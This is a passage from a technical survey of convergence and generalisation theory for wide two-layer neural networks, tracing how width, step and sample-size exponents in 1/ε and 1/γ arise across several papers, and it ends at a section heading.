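Cao and Gu also use initial weights with variance of order 1/m, and their output weights are ±1. Since the ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c, this network is the same, up to a constant, as one with standard Gaussian weights and β = 1/2. The only difference is the scale of the weights, which makes gradients in Cao and Gu's version longer by a factor of order √m and distances shorter by the same factor.

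Training alone does not need a large width. Let q be the surrogate error on the training set and τ the distance that the weights in a layer move from their starting point. The margin assumption keeps the gradient at least of order √m q, so the linear part of a step lowers the loss by about ηmq². The error of the linear approximation can reduce this decrease by at most about ηm τ^(1/3) q². Both quantities are proportional to q², so τ only has to be smaller than a constant, however small ε is.

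To find τ, note that each step lowers the loss by at least about half of η times the squared gradient length. The total decrease is bounded, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the weights then move at most of order √(ηT). With η of order 1/m and T of order ε^-2, this is

τ ≈ 1/(ε√m).

Keeping τ below a constant requires a width of order ε^-2, and this is the width in Cao and Gu's training theorem.

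The other twelve powers come from the step to new data. Gradient descent could end at any of the networks within distance τ of the start, so the proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of all of them together. It splits each network into its linear model and a remainder. The linear models contribute τ√(m/n), which is 1/(ε√n) and does not depend on the width. For the remainder, the proof simply takes its largest possible value, of order √m τ^(4/3). This time there is no factor q to shrink it, and it adds directly to the error:

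√m τ^(4/3) = ε^(-4/3) m^(-1/6).

For the extra term to be at most ε, m^(1/6) must be at least ε^(-7/3), so m must be at least ε^-14. Halving the term takes 64 times as many hidden units. If ε = 0.1 and the constants are 1, the training theorem requires only 100 hidden units. But even with a million, the extra term is about 2.2, so the bound on the error exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

The power 4/3 comes from the worst-case movement of the weights. Suppose only j of the m units of a two-layer network move, each by τ/√j. About m^(3/2) τ/√j units start close enough to zero on a given input to switch. All j moving units can be among them if j is at most about mτ^(2/3). Each contributes an error of up to τ/√j, so the total is up to τ√j, which is about √m τ^(4/3) for the largest such j.

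One of Chen and colleagues' bounds on test error contains the same m^(-1/6) term, but they use that bound only for networks that are wide relative to the sample size. Their training proof works with a constant linearisation error.

The width also grows as ε^-14 in Cao and Gu's SGD paper. For a convex problem with gradients of length √m and ε^-2 steps, the usual step size is of order ε/m. The weights then move at most ε^-2 · √m · ε/m = 1/(ε√m), the same distance τ as before. If the linearisation error must again be below ε, the exponent is the same. Chen and colleagues list this exponent for both papers, which agrees with the table by Nitanda and colleagues.

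Two-layer networks can be analysed without going through the linear model. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of a two-layer ReLU network directly, by 2/√n times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights times the largest distance that any hidden unit moves. In the setting of Cao and Gu, that sum is m. The gradient of each unit is at most q, so no unit moves further than about 1/(εm), and the complexity is of order 1/(ε√n) at any width. Together with the training theorem, this gives a width of ε^-2 for two-layer ReLU networks, with the same ε^-2 steps and ε^-4 examples as before. Neither paper draws this conclusion. Most of the exponent 14 comes from using an argument that also works for deep networks.

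### Gradient descent as smoothed functional gradient descent

Nitanda and colleagues follow the outputs of the network during training instead of its weights. The training loss depends on the network only through its n outputs f(x_i), and it is convex in them. If we could change the outputs directly, we would subtract from each f(x_i) a multiple of

g_i = y_i ℓ′(y_i f(x_i)),

and nothing could stop the loss from falling towards zero. This procedure is called functional gradient descent. It is useless for prediction because it changes the function only at the training inputs.

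Gradient descent on the weights applies the same corrections in smoothed form. To first order, one step changes the output at any input x by

−η · (1/n) · Σ g_i k(x_i, x), with k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩.

The kernel k uses the gradients at the current weights, and near the start of training it is a finite-width version of the NTK, up to scale. A correction at one training input therefore also changes the network's output at every input with a similar gradient, including inputs outside the training set. Training can stall if corrections from different examples cancel.

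The margin rules this out as long as the weights stay near their starting point. With enough hidden units, a margin of γ/2 survives on the training set at initialisation. If the units have since moved by an average distance s, the slopes σ′ have changed by at most K₂s on average, where K₂ bounds the second derivative of the activation. So if s is at most γ/(4K₂), a margin of γ/4 remains, and

‖∇L‖² ≥ (γ²/16) · m^(1−2β) · q².

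Each step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖². The loss starts at log 2, because the paired initialisation makes every output zero, and it can never become negative. Adding up the decreases over T steps gives Theorem 2 of Nitanda and colleagues:

average of q² over T steps ≤ (16 log 2 / (γ²T)) · (m^(2β−1)/η + K),

where K depends only on the bounds on the first two derivatives of the activation. With a step size η of order m^(2β−1), the right-hand side is of order 1/(γ²T), so at least one of the networks reaches a surrogate error of ε within about γ^-2 ε^-2 steps. The inverse square arises because progress slows down as the fit improves. At q = 0.01, the guaranteed decrease in the loss per step is a hundredth of what it is at q = 0.1.

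### The limit on training time and the output scale

Theorem 2 holds only for

T ≤ mγ² / (32 η K₂² log 2).

Beyond this point the proof can't guarantee that the weights are close enough to their initial values. The total distance they move is at most √(2ηT log 2), by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for Cao and Gu, and dividing by √m bounds the average distance per unit. The limit on T comes from requiring this bound to be at most γ/(4K₂).

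With η of order m^(2β−1), the limit is of order γ² m^(2−2β). Training needs γ^-2 ε^-2 steps. Both conditions can hold only if m^(2−2β) is at least of order γ^-4 ε^-2, that is,

m ≥ γ^(-2/(1−β)) · ε^(-1/(1−β)), up to a constant.

This is the width in Corollary 3 of Nitanda and colleagues. Their Corollary 1, which covers only training error, has γ^(-1/(1−β)) instead of γ^(-2/(1−β)). The smaller power looks like a mistake, because the limit on T supports the larger one.

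The output scale β determines how far the weights have to move. With β = 0, a tiny movement of each weight vector changes the output a great deal. The average distance each unit moves over training is then at most about 1/(γεm), compared with 1/(γε√m) for β = 1/2. This distance has to stay below a constant multiple of γ, so the required width grows as ε^-1 for β = 0 and ε^-2 for β = 1/2. As β approaches 1, the exponent of 1/ε grows without limit.

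Ji and Telgarsky attribute a width of ε^-2 to an earlier version of the paper by Nitanda and colleagues. This matches the formula at β = 1/2, so the choice of β alone can explain the improvement to ε^-1 in the later table. Setting β = 0 relies on the paired initialisation. With independent random signs, the initial output would typically have size √m, and the initial loss would be of the same order instead of log 2.

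The constants are large too. For tanh units, K₁ = 1 and K₂ ≈ 0.77. With a margin of 0.2 and the largest step size that Theorem 2 allows, reaching a training error of 1% takes about 40 million steps. The required width is about 170,000 for β = 0 and about 30 billion for β = 1/2.

At β = 1/2 the exponent is the same as in Cao and Gu's training theorem for ReLU networks, so the smooth activation does not improve the power of ε for training. The two papers differ in the generalisation argument, where Nitanda and colleagues bound the complexity of the network itself. Their bound contains the factor m^(1/2−β) times the distance √(ηT) that the weights can move. When η is of order m^(2β−1), this product is of order √T, and the width cancels apart from logarithms. Of the thirteen powers of 1/ε between ε^-14 and ε^-1 in the comparison table, twelve therefore come from the generalisation argument and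 one from the output scale.

### Fewer steps from a bound on the loss

Theorem 3 of Nitanda and colleagues bounds the training loss instead of the squared surrogate error. Its proof compares the networks along the training path with a reference network, in which each hidden unit has moved from its starting point by at most α in the direction given by the separator v. The reference network classifies every training example correctly, with y f(x) at least αγm^(1−β)/4, so its loss is at most exp(−αγm^(1−β)/4).

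If the loss were convex in the weights, a standard argument would bound the average loss during training by the loss of the reference network plus its squared distance from the start divided by 2ηT, and a small term of order 1/T. The loss is only nearly convex, so a further term appears. For β = 0 and η of order 1/m, the terms that matter are

average loss ≤ exp(−αγm/4) + (αm)²/T + √T/(γm),

up to constant factors. We can now choose α, T and m in turn. The first term is ε if αm = 4 log(1/ε)/γ. With this choice, the second term is of order ε after

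T = γ^-2 ε^-1 log²(1/ε)

steps, and the third is of order ε at a width of

m = γ^-2 ε^(-3/2) log(1/ε).

Theorem 3 needs fewer steps than Theorem 2 by a factor of about 1/ε, but it needs a greater width, again because of an additive error. In Theorem 2, the weights only have to stay close enough to preserve part of the margin, and with ε^-1 steps a width of about ε^(-1/2) would be enough for that. In Theorem 3, the deviation from convexity adds to the loss and has to be below ε, which multiplies the width by another factor of 1/ε.

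Nitanda and colleagues restrict their corollary to widths of about ε^(-3/2) because they fix α at order γε^(3/2). Theorem 3 leaves α free, and setting it to 4 log(1/ε)/(γm) also keeps every term at order ε or below for any larger width m.

The corollary also covers only β = 0. For other values of β, the same substitution requires m^(1−β) to be at least of order ε^(-3/2).

| Output scale β | Width with ε^-2 steps | Width with ε^-1 steps |
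|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε^-1 | ε^(-3/2) |
| 1/2 | ε^-2 | ε^-3 |
| 3/4 | ε^-4 | ε^-6 |

The √T in the last term of the loss bound comes from a general estimate of how far the weights move, √(2ηT log 2), which is of order ε^(1/4) in the setting of the corollary. After showing that the loss is small, Nitanda and colleagues prove that the weights move only about ε^(3/4), up to logarithms. At ε = 0.01 the first estimate is ten times too large. They use the smaller distance in their generalisation bound, but the width condition still depends on the larger one.

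## Analyses in which the width grows only logarithmically

In the proofs so far, powers of 1/ε entered the width in two ways. Some proofs added an approximation error to the loss or to the test error, and only a large width could push it below ε. Others bounded the movement of the weights by a quantity that grew like √T. Ji and Telgarsky avoid both. Their training theorem uses the quantity

λ = (4/γ) · (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)),

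which has nothing to do with the eigenvalue λ₀. If the width m is at least 4096 λ²/γ^6 and the step size η is any constant up to 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ the training loss, averaged over the first

T = 2λ²/(ηε)

steps, is at most ε. In the width, ε appears only inside a logarithm.

### A reference point with small loss

The margin assumption gives each hidden unit r a direction a_r v(w_r)/√m. These directions form a matrix U with norm at most 1. If the network is wide enough, U separates all training examples at initialization with a margin only slightly below γ. The proof compares the weights during training with the reference point W̄ = W₀ + λU, which is at most λ from the initial weights W₀.

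The analysis takes the gradient features of the current network, at weights W_t, and uses them in a linear model with weights W̄. It never evaluates the network itself at W̄. Let L_t(W̄) be the training loss of that linear model. The aim is to keep L_t(W̄) at or below ε/4 at every step. Since the logistic loss of z is at most exp(−z), it is enough that the linear model's output times the label is at least ln(4/ε) on every example.

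This output has three parts:

- The initial output of the network. It can have the wrong sign, but its size is at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)).
- The change that switching units cause in the contribution of the initial weights W₀.
- λ times the margin of U under the current activation pattern.

Suppose no unit has moved further than s = 4λ/(γ√m). With high probability, at most a share s + γ²/16 of the units then start close enough to zero to switch on any given training input x. Each of them changes the second part by at most s/√m, because its starting value w_r · x was itself no larger than s. Over all switching units this adds up to at most

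√m · s · (s + γ²/16) = 16λ²/(γ²√m) + λγ/4.

A width of 4096 λ²/γ^6 makes the first term on the right at most λγ/4 as well, so the second part is at most λγ/2. Switching also lowers the margin of U, but by no more than the share of switching units, and at least 3γ/4 remains. The output of the linear model is therefore at least

3λγ/4 − λγ/2 − √(2 ln(4n/δ)) = ln(4/ε),

where the equality is just the definition of λ.

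The approximation error here is part of the output, inside the exponential, so it only has to be small compared with λγ, which is a sum of logarithms and is at least 1. In Cao and Gu's generalisation argument, the corresponding error is outside the exponential and has to be smaller than ε.

### One inequality for every step

Let L be the training loss and q_t the surrogate error on the training set at step t. One step of gradient descent changes the squared distance to W̄ as follows:

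‖W_{t+1} − W̄‖² = ‖W_t − W̄‖² − 2η⟨∇L(W_t), W_t − W̄⟩ + η²‖∇L(W_t)‖².

The middle term is where the ReLU helps. Multiplying all hidden weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c, and it follows that ⟨∇f(x; W_t), W_t⟩ = f(x; W_t). At the current weights, the linear model and the network agree exactly. Convexity of the logistic loss in the output then gives

⟨∇L(W_t), W_t − W̄⟩ ≥ L(W_t) − L_t(W̄),

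without any error term. For the last term, the gradient has length at most q_t, and q_t is at most 1 and at most L(W_t). With η ≤ 1, the term is at most ηL(W_t). Together these bounds give Lemma 2.6 of Ji and Telgarsky:

ηL(W_t) ≤ ‖W_t − W̄‖² − ‖W_{t+1} − W̄‖² + 2ηL_t(W̄).

The lemma holds at any width and for any choice of W̄. The width matters only for keeping L_t(W̄) at ε/4. When we add up the inequality over the first t steps, all the distances cancel except the first and the last:

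η · (sum of L over the first t steps) + ‖W_t − W̄‖² ≤ λ² + ηεt/2.

At t = T the right-hand side is 2λ², and dividing by ηT gives an average loss of at most ε.

### The sum of the loss derivatives

The argument so far assumes that no unit moves further than 4λ/(γ√m) before step T. In one step a unit moves by at most ηq_t/√m, so we need the sum of ηq_t over training to stay below 4λ/γ.

Suppose the assumption has held for all steps before t. The summed inequality then puts W_t within √2 λ of W̄, and hence within (1 + √2)λ of the starting point. On the other hand, U still has a margin of at least 3γ/4 on every example, so each earlier step τ moved the weights along U by at least (3γ/4)ηq_τ. The progress along U cannot exceed the total distance:

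(3γ/4) · (sum of ηq_τ) ≤ (1 + √2)λ.

The sum is at most 3.22 λ/γ, which is below 4λ/γ, so the assumption also holds at step t and, by induction, up to step T. Albert Novikoff similarly compared progress along a separator with the length of the weight vector in his 1962 convergence proof for the perceptron, an early linear classifier.

Cao and Gu bound the sum of the squares q_t² and then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as do Nitanda and colleagues. The inequality bounds the sum of q_t by √T times the square root of the sum of squares. This bound is tight when q_t is the same at every step, but q_t falls during successful training. If q_t = 1/t for 10,000 steps, the sum is 9.8, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 128. In the setting of Ji and Telgarsky, using Cauchy–Schwarz would multiply the bound on the movement by about 1/√ε. Their width condition grows with the fourth power of the movement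 bound, so the width would go back up to ε^-2.

The bound on the sum of the losses removes the powers of 1/ε, and the projection onto U matters less. Since q_t never exceeds the loss, the summed inequality already bounds the sum of ηq_t by 2λ², which is also logarithmic in 1/ε. For n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 23 times larger than the bound of 4λ/γ obtained with the projection, and the ratio grows only logarithmically.

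### Where the eight powers of the inverse margin come from

Since λ is itself proportional to 1/γ, the number of steps is of order γ^-2 ε^-1, up to logarithms, and the width is of order

(ln(n/δ) + ln²(1/ε)) / γ^8.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, we can derive the exponent 8 in the width requirement as follows. Reaching a given output requires moving a distance of 1/γ along the separator. Converting that distance into a bound on the sum of derivatives adds another factor of 1/γ, because each step is guaranteed only progress proportional to γ. Each unit can therefore move by up to s = γ^-2/√m. A share s of the m units may switch on or off, each with a starting value of up to s, and the output scale divides their total by √m. The output therefore changes by √m s² = γ^-4/√m, which must stay below a constant. So √m must be of order γ^-4, and m of order γ^-8.

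The other parts of the proof would be satisfied with less.

| What the width has to ensure | Width, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| U separates the training examples at the start | γ^-2 |
| Random variation in the number of units close to switching does no harm | γ^-4 |
| U keeps most of its margin when units switch | γ^-6 |
| Switching units barely change the contribution of the initial weights | γ^-8 |

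Halving the margin γ multiplies the required width by 256 and the number of steps by 4. The width is therefore polylogarithmic in n only for data whose margin stays fixed as n grows. With random labels, γ is at most of order 1/√n, so γ^-8 is at least of order n^4. The version of the theorem for one-pass SGD has the same γ^-8 dependence.

### Smooth activations and self-bounded weak convexity

For smooth activations the margin exponent can be halved. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, study functions such as tanh and softplus, log(1 + e^z), with β = 1/2. Their proof is based on the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. For a convex function no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative. For the network, they show that every eigenvalue is at least

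−(K₂/√m) · L(W),

where K₂ bounds the second derivative of the activation and inputs have length at most 1. They call this property self-bounded weak convexity. Ordinary weak convexity allows the same amount of negative curvature everywhere, but here the allowance shrinks along with the loss.

The Hessian of the loss on one example is the sum of two parts. The first is ℓ″ times the outer product of the gradient ∇f with itself, and it has no negative eigenvalues. The second is ℓ′ times the Hessian of the network output. The output Hessian has size at most K₂/√m, and |ℓ′| ≤ ℓ for the logistic loss, so the second part has size at most K₂/√m times the loss.

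To use this, Taheri and Thrampoulidis compare the current weights W_t with a good solution W at most D away. A Taylor expansion between the two involves the curvature at some point in between, and therefore the loss at that point, which could be high. Suppose κD² ≤ 1, where κ = K₂/√m. If the loss on the segment between W_t and W is highest at an interior point V, its slope along the segment is zero at V. Between V and either end, negative curvature can lower the loss by at most κD²L(V)/2, which is at most L(V)/2. The loss on the segment is therefore never more than twice the larger of the losses at its ends.

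The deviation from convexity is then at most a small fraction of L(W_t) + L(W), provided κD² is small enough. Subtracting the fraction of L(W_t) from the loss on the other side of the inequality leaves the usual convergence proof for convex functions, with worse constants. The condition holds when √m is at least a constant times D², so the required width grows with the fourth power of the distance to a good solution. In their theorem, this is the distance from the starting point to W, because they also show that gradient descent never moves more than four times that distance from the start. Their loss bound holds for the last step, whereas the one by Ji and Telgarsky is for the average over all steps.

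When neural tangent features separate the data, there is a network with training loss 1/T at distance (2C + ln T)/γ from the start, where C bounds the initial output on the training examples. This gives a width of order

(2C + ln T)^4 / γ^4.

C may grow with the input dimension, so the comparison with γ^-8 is not entirely fair for ordinary random weights.

The near-convexity inequality of Nitanda and colleagues has almost the same form. Its excess is proportional to the surrogate error, which never exceeds the loss. But they use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to average the excess over training and multiply it by a squared distance that grows with T, which produces the additive term behind their ε^(-3/2). Subtracting the excess from the loss at each step and keeping the distance to the reference network fixed would have removed that power.

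The exponents in γ^-4 and γ^-8 differ because the two analyses depend on different distances. The smooth case uses the total distance, which is of order 1/γ. The ReLU proof uses the largest movement of any single unit, which is bounded by γ^-2/√m, although the root-mean-square movement per unit is only of order γ^-1/√m. If the units close to switching moved only by this root-mean-square amount, the count for ReLU networks would also give γ^-4, but the proof must cover the case where those units move the most.

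The logarithms come from the exponential tail of the logistic loss. Taheri and Thrampoulidis point out that if the loss fell only like u^-p as the output u grows, reaching a loss of 1/T would require an output of order T^(1/p), and the width would grow as T^(4/p). For p = 2 and T = 10,000, T^(4/p) is 10^8, while (ln T)^4 is about 7,200.

### ReLU networks with other losses

The Hessian argument fails for ReLU networks because the output is piecewise linear in the hidden weights, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. All the deviation from convexity comes from the kinks, where hidden units switch between active and inactive. Lei and colleagues replace the curvature bound with a count of the units that can switch. Their Theorem 3 covers any convex, smooth and non-negative loss with |ℓ′| ≤ ℓ, which includes the logistic loss and losses with polynomial tails.

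For a reference network W*, let

C* = 3ηT L(W*) + ‖W₀ − W*‖².

If the network is wide enough and η is small enough, the sum of ηL(W_t) over training is at most C*, the squared distance to W* never exceeds C*, and no hidden unit moves further than C*/√m. The last bound uses the cruder argument described above, which replaces the sum of the losses' derivatives with the sum of the losses.

Their substitute for convexity is the inequality

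⟨∇L(W_t), W_t − W*⟩ ≥ L(W_t) − L(W*) − √(k/m) · ‖W_t − W*‖ · L(W_t),

where k bounds the number of units that start close enough to zero to switch on a given training input. The error is again proportional to the current loss, so the proof can absorb it if the factor in front is small. The share k/m is of order C*/√m and the distance is at most √C*, which makes the factor of order C*/m^(1/4). The required width is therefore of order C*^4, or the eighth power of the distance to a good solution, compared with the fourth power for smooth activations.

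For the logistic loss on separable data, C* is of order (ln T)²/γ², and the width is (ln T)^8/γ^8. Theorem 3 extends the optimisation result to other losses, but for the logistic loss it requires more powers of the logarithm than Ji and Telgarsky's result and the same power of 1/γ. Its main improvement for the logistic loss is in the number of examples. For a loss that falls like u^-p, the same substitution gives a width of T^(8/p)/γ^8, which is polynomial rather than logarithmic in T.

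For deeper ReLU networks, the analysis by Li and colleagues also requires a width of order γ^-8 at fixed depth. It improves the dependence on depth over earlier work but keeps the same margin exponent.

### Paired and enlarged initial weights

Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, bring the width for ReLU networks down to γ^-2 log n. The hidden units start in the same cancelling pairs as in the proof by Nitanda and colleagues. The abstract credits the improvement to this pairing. The detailed proof has a second ingredient that matters at least as much: it multiplies the Gaussian starting weights by a very large factor,

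B = 8ρ²n√m / (5εδ), with ρ = 2 ln(4/ε)/γ.

The factor B prevents any unit from switching on or off on a training example. With η = 1, a unit moves by at most 1/√m per step, because −ℓ′ never exceeds 1, so it moves by at most T/√m over the T = 2ρ²/ε steps of training. B is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every product w_r · x_i starts further than T/√m from zero. The gradient features then never change on the training set, where the network is exactly a linear model.

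In the proof by Ji and Telgarsky, the second part of the output is zero because no unit switches on or off, and the first is zero because of the pairing. The only remaining requirement is that U separates the training examples at the start, and 16 ln(2n/δ)/γ² units are enough for this. The width needed for training no longer depends on the target error. The number of steps is of order ε^-1 γ^-2 ln²(1/ε), which no longer depends on n.

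The pairing makes such large weights possible, since without it the initial output would be of order B. For γ = 0.2, ε = δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the width is about 5,800 and B is about 4 × 10^13. Neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are about 4 million apart, while no unit moves further than about 10,000 during training, so most of the weights would not change if the network were trained in single precision.

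A rough count suggests that a much smaller factor would be enough. If the initial weights are B times larger, a movement of s can switch only a share s/B of the units. Ji and Telgarsky's condition √m ≥ 64λ/γ³ then becomes B√m ≥ 64λ/γ³, up to a constant. With √m of order 1/γ, a factor B of order γ^-3 is enough, up to logarithms, if a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's controls the number of units close to switching. The intermediate choice B = √m, which for ReLU units amounts to setting the output scale β to 0, gives a width of order γ^-4. A good part of the eighth power therefore reflects the usual scale of the initial weights rather than the difficulty of the data.

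β also affects the required width in regression. Munteanu and colleagues train paired ReLU networks on the squared loss without the factor 1/√m in the output, which reduces the required width from n^4/λ₀^4 to n²/λ₀². Both exponents halve because each unit has to move only n/(λ₀m) instead of n/(λ₀√m).

### Training both layers

Enlarged weights make the network more linear. Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, obtains a similar width without enlarging them. He trains both layers of a ReLU network from roughly PyTorch's default initialisation, in which the output weights have variance 1/m and the hidden weights have variance 1/d. One-pass SGD then reaches a test error of ε with a width of order γ^-2 and about γ^-2 ε^-1 steps, up to logarithmic factors.

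In this theorem the weights may move a distance of order √m, as large as the norm of the initial weight matrix, whereas in the proof by Ji and Telgarsky they move at most (1 + √2)λ in total at any width. Telgarsky shows that with a constant step size, the first step has norm at least γ√m. The output weights start with a norm of about 1, which limits the gradient of the hidden weights to about the same norm. In a very wide network, nearly all of the first step is therefore a change in the output weights, and this change is far larger than their initial norm.

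A ReLU unit's activation pattern depends only on the direction of its weight vector, so the weights can move far while the pattern stays stable. The "low rotation" of the title means that the vectors' directions change little, though their lengths may change a great deal. Telgarsky describes the proof as a variant of the perceptron argument, like the earlier proofs with γ^-8, but outside the linearised regime.

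He also analyses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps. With a similar width, the trained network's margin, divided by the squared length of its weights, reaches at least γ/4096. Earlier general results showed only that this normalised margin eventually stops shrinking, so it could remain arbitrarily small.

Two differences limit the comparison with γ^-8. Telgarsky defines the margin using the features of both layers, so γ is not quite the same number. The theorems also cover only one-pass SGD and gradient flow, so it remains open whether γ^-2 suffices for full-batch gradient descent with constant steps.

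| Analysis | Network and initial weights | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU, standard Gaussian | γ^-8 (ln(n/δ) + ln²(1/ε)) |
| Lei and colleagues | ReLU, paired Gaussian | γ^-8 (ln T)^8 |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | smooth, initial output at most C | γ^-4 (2C + ln T)^4 |
| Munteanu and colleagues | ReLU, paired and enlarged Gaussian | γ^-2 ln(n/δ) |
| Telgarsky | ReLU, both layers trained | γ^-2, up to logarithms |

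### Lower bounds on the width

To bound how much further the exponent of 1/γ could fall, Munteanu and colleagues consider n equally spaced points on the unit circle with alternating labels. The margin γ of this data set is at least of order 1/n, so if the width must grow at least linearly in n, it must also grow at least linearly in 1/γ.

The first lower bound applies to every two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, no matter how it was trained. Moving each point towards the origin until it lies on the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| = 1 changes the size of the network's output but not its sign. Along the diamond the output is piecewise linear, and its slope can change only at the four corners and at the two points where each hidden unit switches on or off. A network with m hidden units therefore has at most 2m + 4 slope changes. To classify three neighbouring points with alternating labels correctly,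 the network needs at least one slope change between them, because a linear function cannot go from positive to negative and back. There are n/3 separate triples, so a network that classifies all n points correctly has at least n/6 − 2 hidden units, which is 198 for 1,200 points. A network with fewer than 98 units misclassifies more than 200 of those 1,200 points.

If a proof also requires the tangent features to separate the data at the random starting weights, the lower bound rises to γ^-1 log n. The bound comes from dividing the points into groups of four neighbours. Unless some hidden unit switches within a group, the linear model on the tangent features applies the same linear function to all four points and misclassifies at least one. A random unit switches within a given group with probability only about 6/n. Covering all the groups is the coupon collector's problem, so it takes of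 order n log n units. The γ^-1 log n bound improves on Ji and Telgarsky's bound of γ^(-1/2), which comes from noisy XOR data. Neither bound rules out gradient descent succeeding at a smaller width by leaving the linearised regime.

The third lower bound concerns one step of the proof and assumes the separator U from above, in which each unit follows v(w_r). The margin of U on an example is an average of m random terms with mean γ. For the points on the circle, the variance of these terms does not shrink with γ, so the average is reliably positive on all n examples only if m is of order γ^-2 log n. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore tight here, and a smaller width would require a different separator.

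When the inputs are two-dimensional, a smaller width of γ^-1 log n is enough to train the network. Munteanu and colleagues show this by dividing the plane into sectors, counting how many random weight vectors fall into each, and rescaling the vectors so that every sector has the total influence it would have in an infinitely wide network. This removes most of the random variation. The number of sectors grows like (1/γ)^(d−1) with the input dimension d, so the method has no advantage in three or more dimensions.

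For higher dimensions they conjecture that γ^-2 is the right order for any algorithm, up to logarithmic factors. Their candidate for a hard data set is 1/γ² random points with random labels in about log(1/γ) dimensions. If its margin is of order γ, a network that fits the labels must store 1/γ² random bits. Rounding the weights shows that each hidden unit can store only a power of log(1/γ) bits, so the width must be nearly γ^-2. The argument still needs a lower bound on the margin of these points that matches the upper bound of order 1/√n for random labels.

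## How many training examples are needed

Every analysis also has to bound the gap between performance on the training set and on new data. The number of examples needed for this falls from ε^-4 in the early analyses to ε^-1 in the later ones. With constants of 1 and ε = 0.01, that is a drop from 100 million examples to 100. The later proofs need fewer examples because they use a better estimate of how far training moves the weights and a bound on sampling error that shrinks when mistakes are rare.

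### Fitting random signs

For a network chosen in advance, the average of −ℓ′ over n fresh examples typically differs from its true mean by an amount of order 1/√n. A trained network is different because training has adapted it to these particular examples. The usual solution is to bound the gap for every network that training could reach, all at once. The bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of this class of networks,

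R = average over random signs b of the maximum over f of (1/n) · Σ b_i f(x_i),

where b₁, …, b_n are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

for the whole class, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Linear functions show how large R is. Suppose f(x) is the inner product of W with a feature vector of length at most 1, and W lies within a distance B of some fixed centre. The centre contributes nothing to R because the random signs b_i average to zero. The W that best fits the signs lies at distance B from the centre, in the direction of the sum of b_i times the i-th feature vector. This sum has a length of at most about √n, since the cross terms in its squared length cancel on average, so R is at most B/√n. Getting R below ε therefore takes about B²/ε² examples, and the sample sizes in early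 results differ mainly in their value of B.

### From ε^-4 to ε^-2

In the generalisation theorem of Nitanda and colleagues, a training example counts as fitted only if y f(x) exceeds a threshold, which we can set to 1. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction (1 + e)q of the examples miss the threshold, where q is the surrogate error on the training set. The test error is at most a constant times q, plus a term of order 1/√n, plus a complexity term of order

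m^(1/2−β) · D · √(d/n),

up to logarithms. Here d is the input dimension and D bounds the distance that the weights move in total. The factor m^(1/2−β) is the typical length of the network's gradient, so its product with D plays the role of B.

Substituting the two settings from the comparison table gives the following.

- In the narrower setting, D is √(ηT) and the product is of order √T, as before. With T = γ^-2 ε^-2 steps, this is 1/(γε). The complexity term falls below ε at n = d/(γ²ε⁴).
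- In the setting with fewer examples, β is 0, D is about ε^(3/4) and √m is about γ^-1 ε^(-3/4). The product is 1/γ, which gives n = d/(γ²ε²).

Two of the four powers of 1/ε in the narrower setting therefore come from the estimate √(ηT), the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound that increases the required width. The ε^-4 in Cao and Gu's gradient descent paper arises the same way, since their linear models also contribute 1/(ε√n).

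The corollary in the paper lists γ^-2 ε^-4 for the narrower setting and ε^-2 for the other. The factor γ^-2 belongs in both, so its absence from the second looks like an oversight. At a margin of 0.2, this factor multiplies the sample size by 25. The corollary also treats d as a constant, which hides a factor of 1,000 for images with 1,000 pixels.

The bound on the number of examples depends on the dimension d because the proof writes the change in the network as a weighted average of simple functions, each determined by two weight vectors, or 2d numbers. The proof then counts how many of these functions can be distinguished on the sample, and the logarithm of that count grows like d.

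For convex activations with σ(0) = 0, such as softplus minus log 2, Nitanda and colleagues have a second bound without the factor √d. It replaces D with D plus a bound on the length of the longest initial weight vector. In the setting with fewer examples, the weights move only about ε^(3/4), so the initial length dominates and n rises to γ^-2 ε^-3.5. At ε = 0.01, this is better than d/(γ²ε²) only if d exceeds 1,000. With standard Gaussian initial weights, the second bound is never better, because the initial vectors have a length of about √d.

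### Bounding each hidden unit separately

Ji and Telgarsky have no factor of d, and they get to ε^-2 with a polylogarithmic width. Their proof uses the fact that no hidden unit moves further than s = 4λ/(γ√m), where λ is of order 1/γ up to logarithms. To bound R, they let each hidden unit choose its own best fit to the random signs, independently of the others. One unit contributes at most s/√n, divided by the output scale √m. Summing over m units gives

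R ≤ s√(m/n) = 4λ/(γ√n),

and the width cancels.

The rest is bookkeeping. The function −ℓ′ has a slope of at most 1/4, so applying it to the output divides the bound on R by 4. The gap is twice the complexity, and the classification error is at most twice the surrogate error. With λ written out, the test error is at most

2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / (γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The middle term is the largest sampling term, and it is of order ε when n is of order 1/(γ⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

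The fourth power of 1/γ comes from treating the units separately. If every unit moved by the full distance s, the weights as a whole would move √m · s = 4λ/γ, but the training proof shows that they move at most (1 + √2)λ. The class therefore includes many networks that gradient descent cannot reach, and B is too large by a factor of order 1/γ. Since n grows with B², the sample size is too large by a factor of order γ^-2. Nitanda and colleagues use the total distance, and so get γ^-2 instead of γ^-4.

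### Sampling error when mistakes are rare

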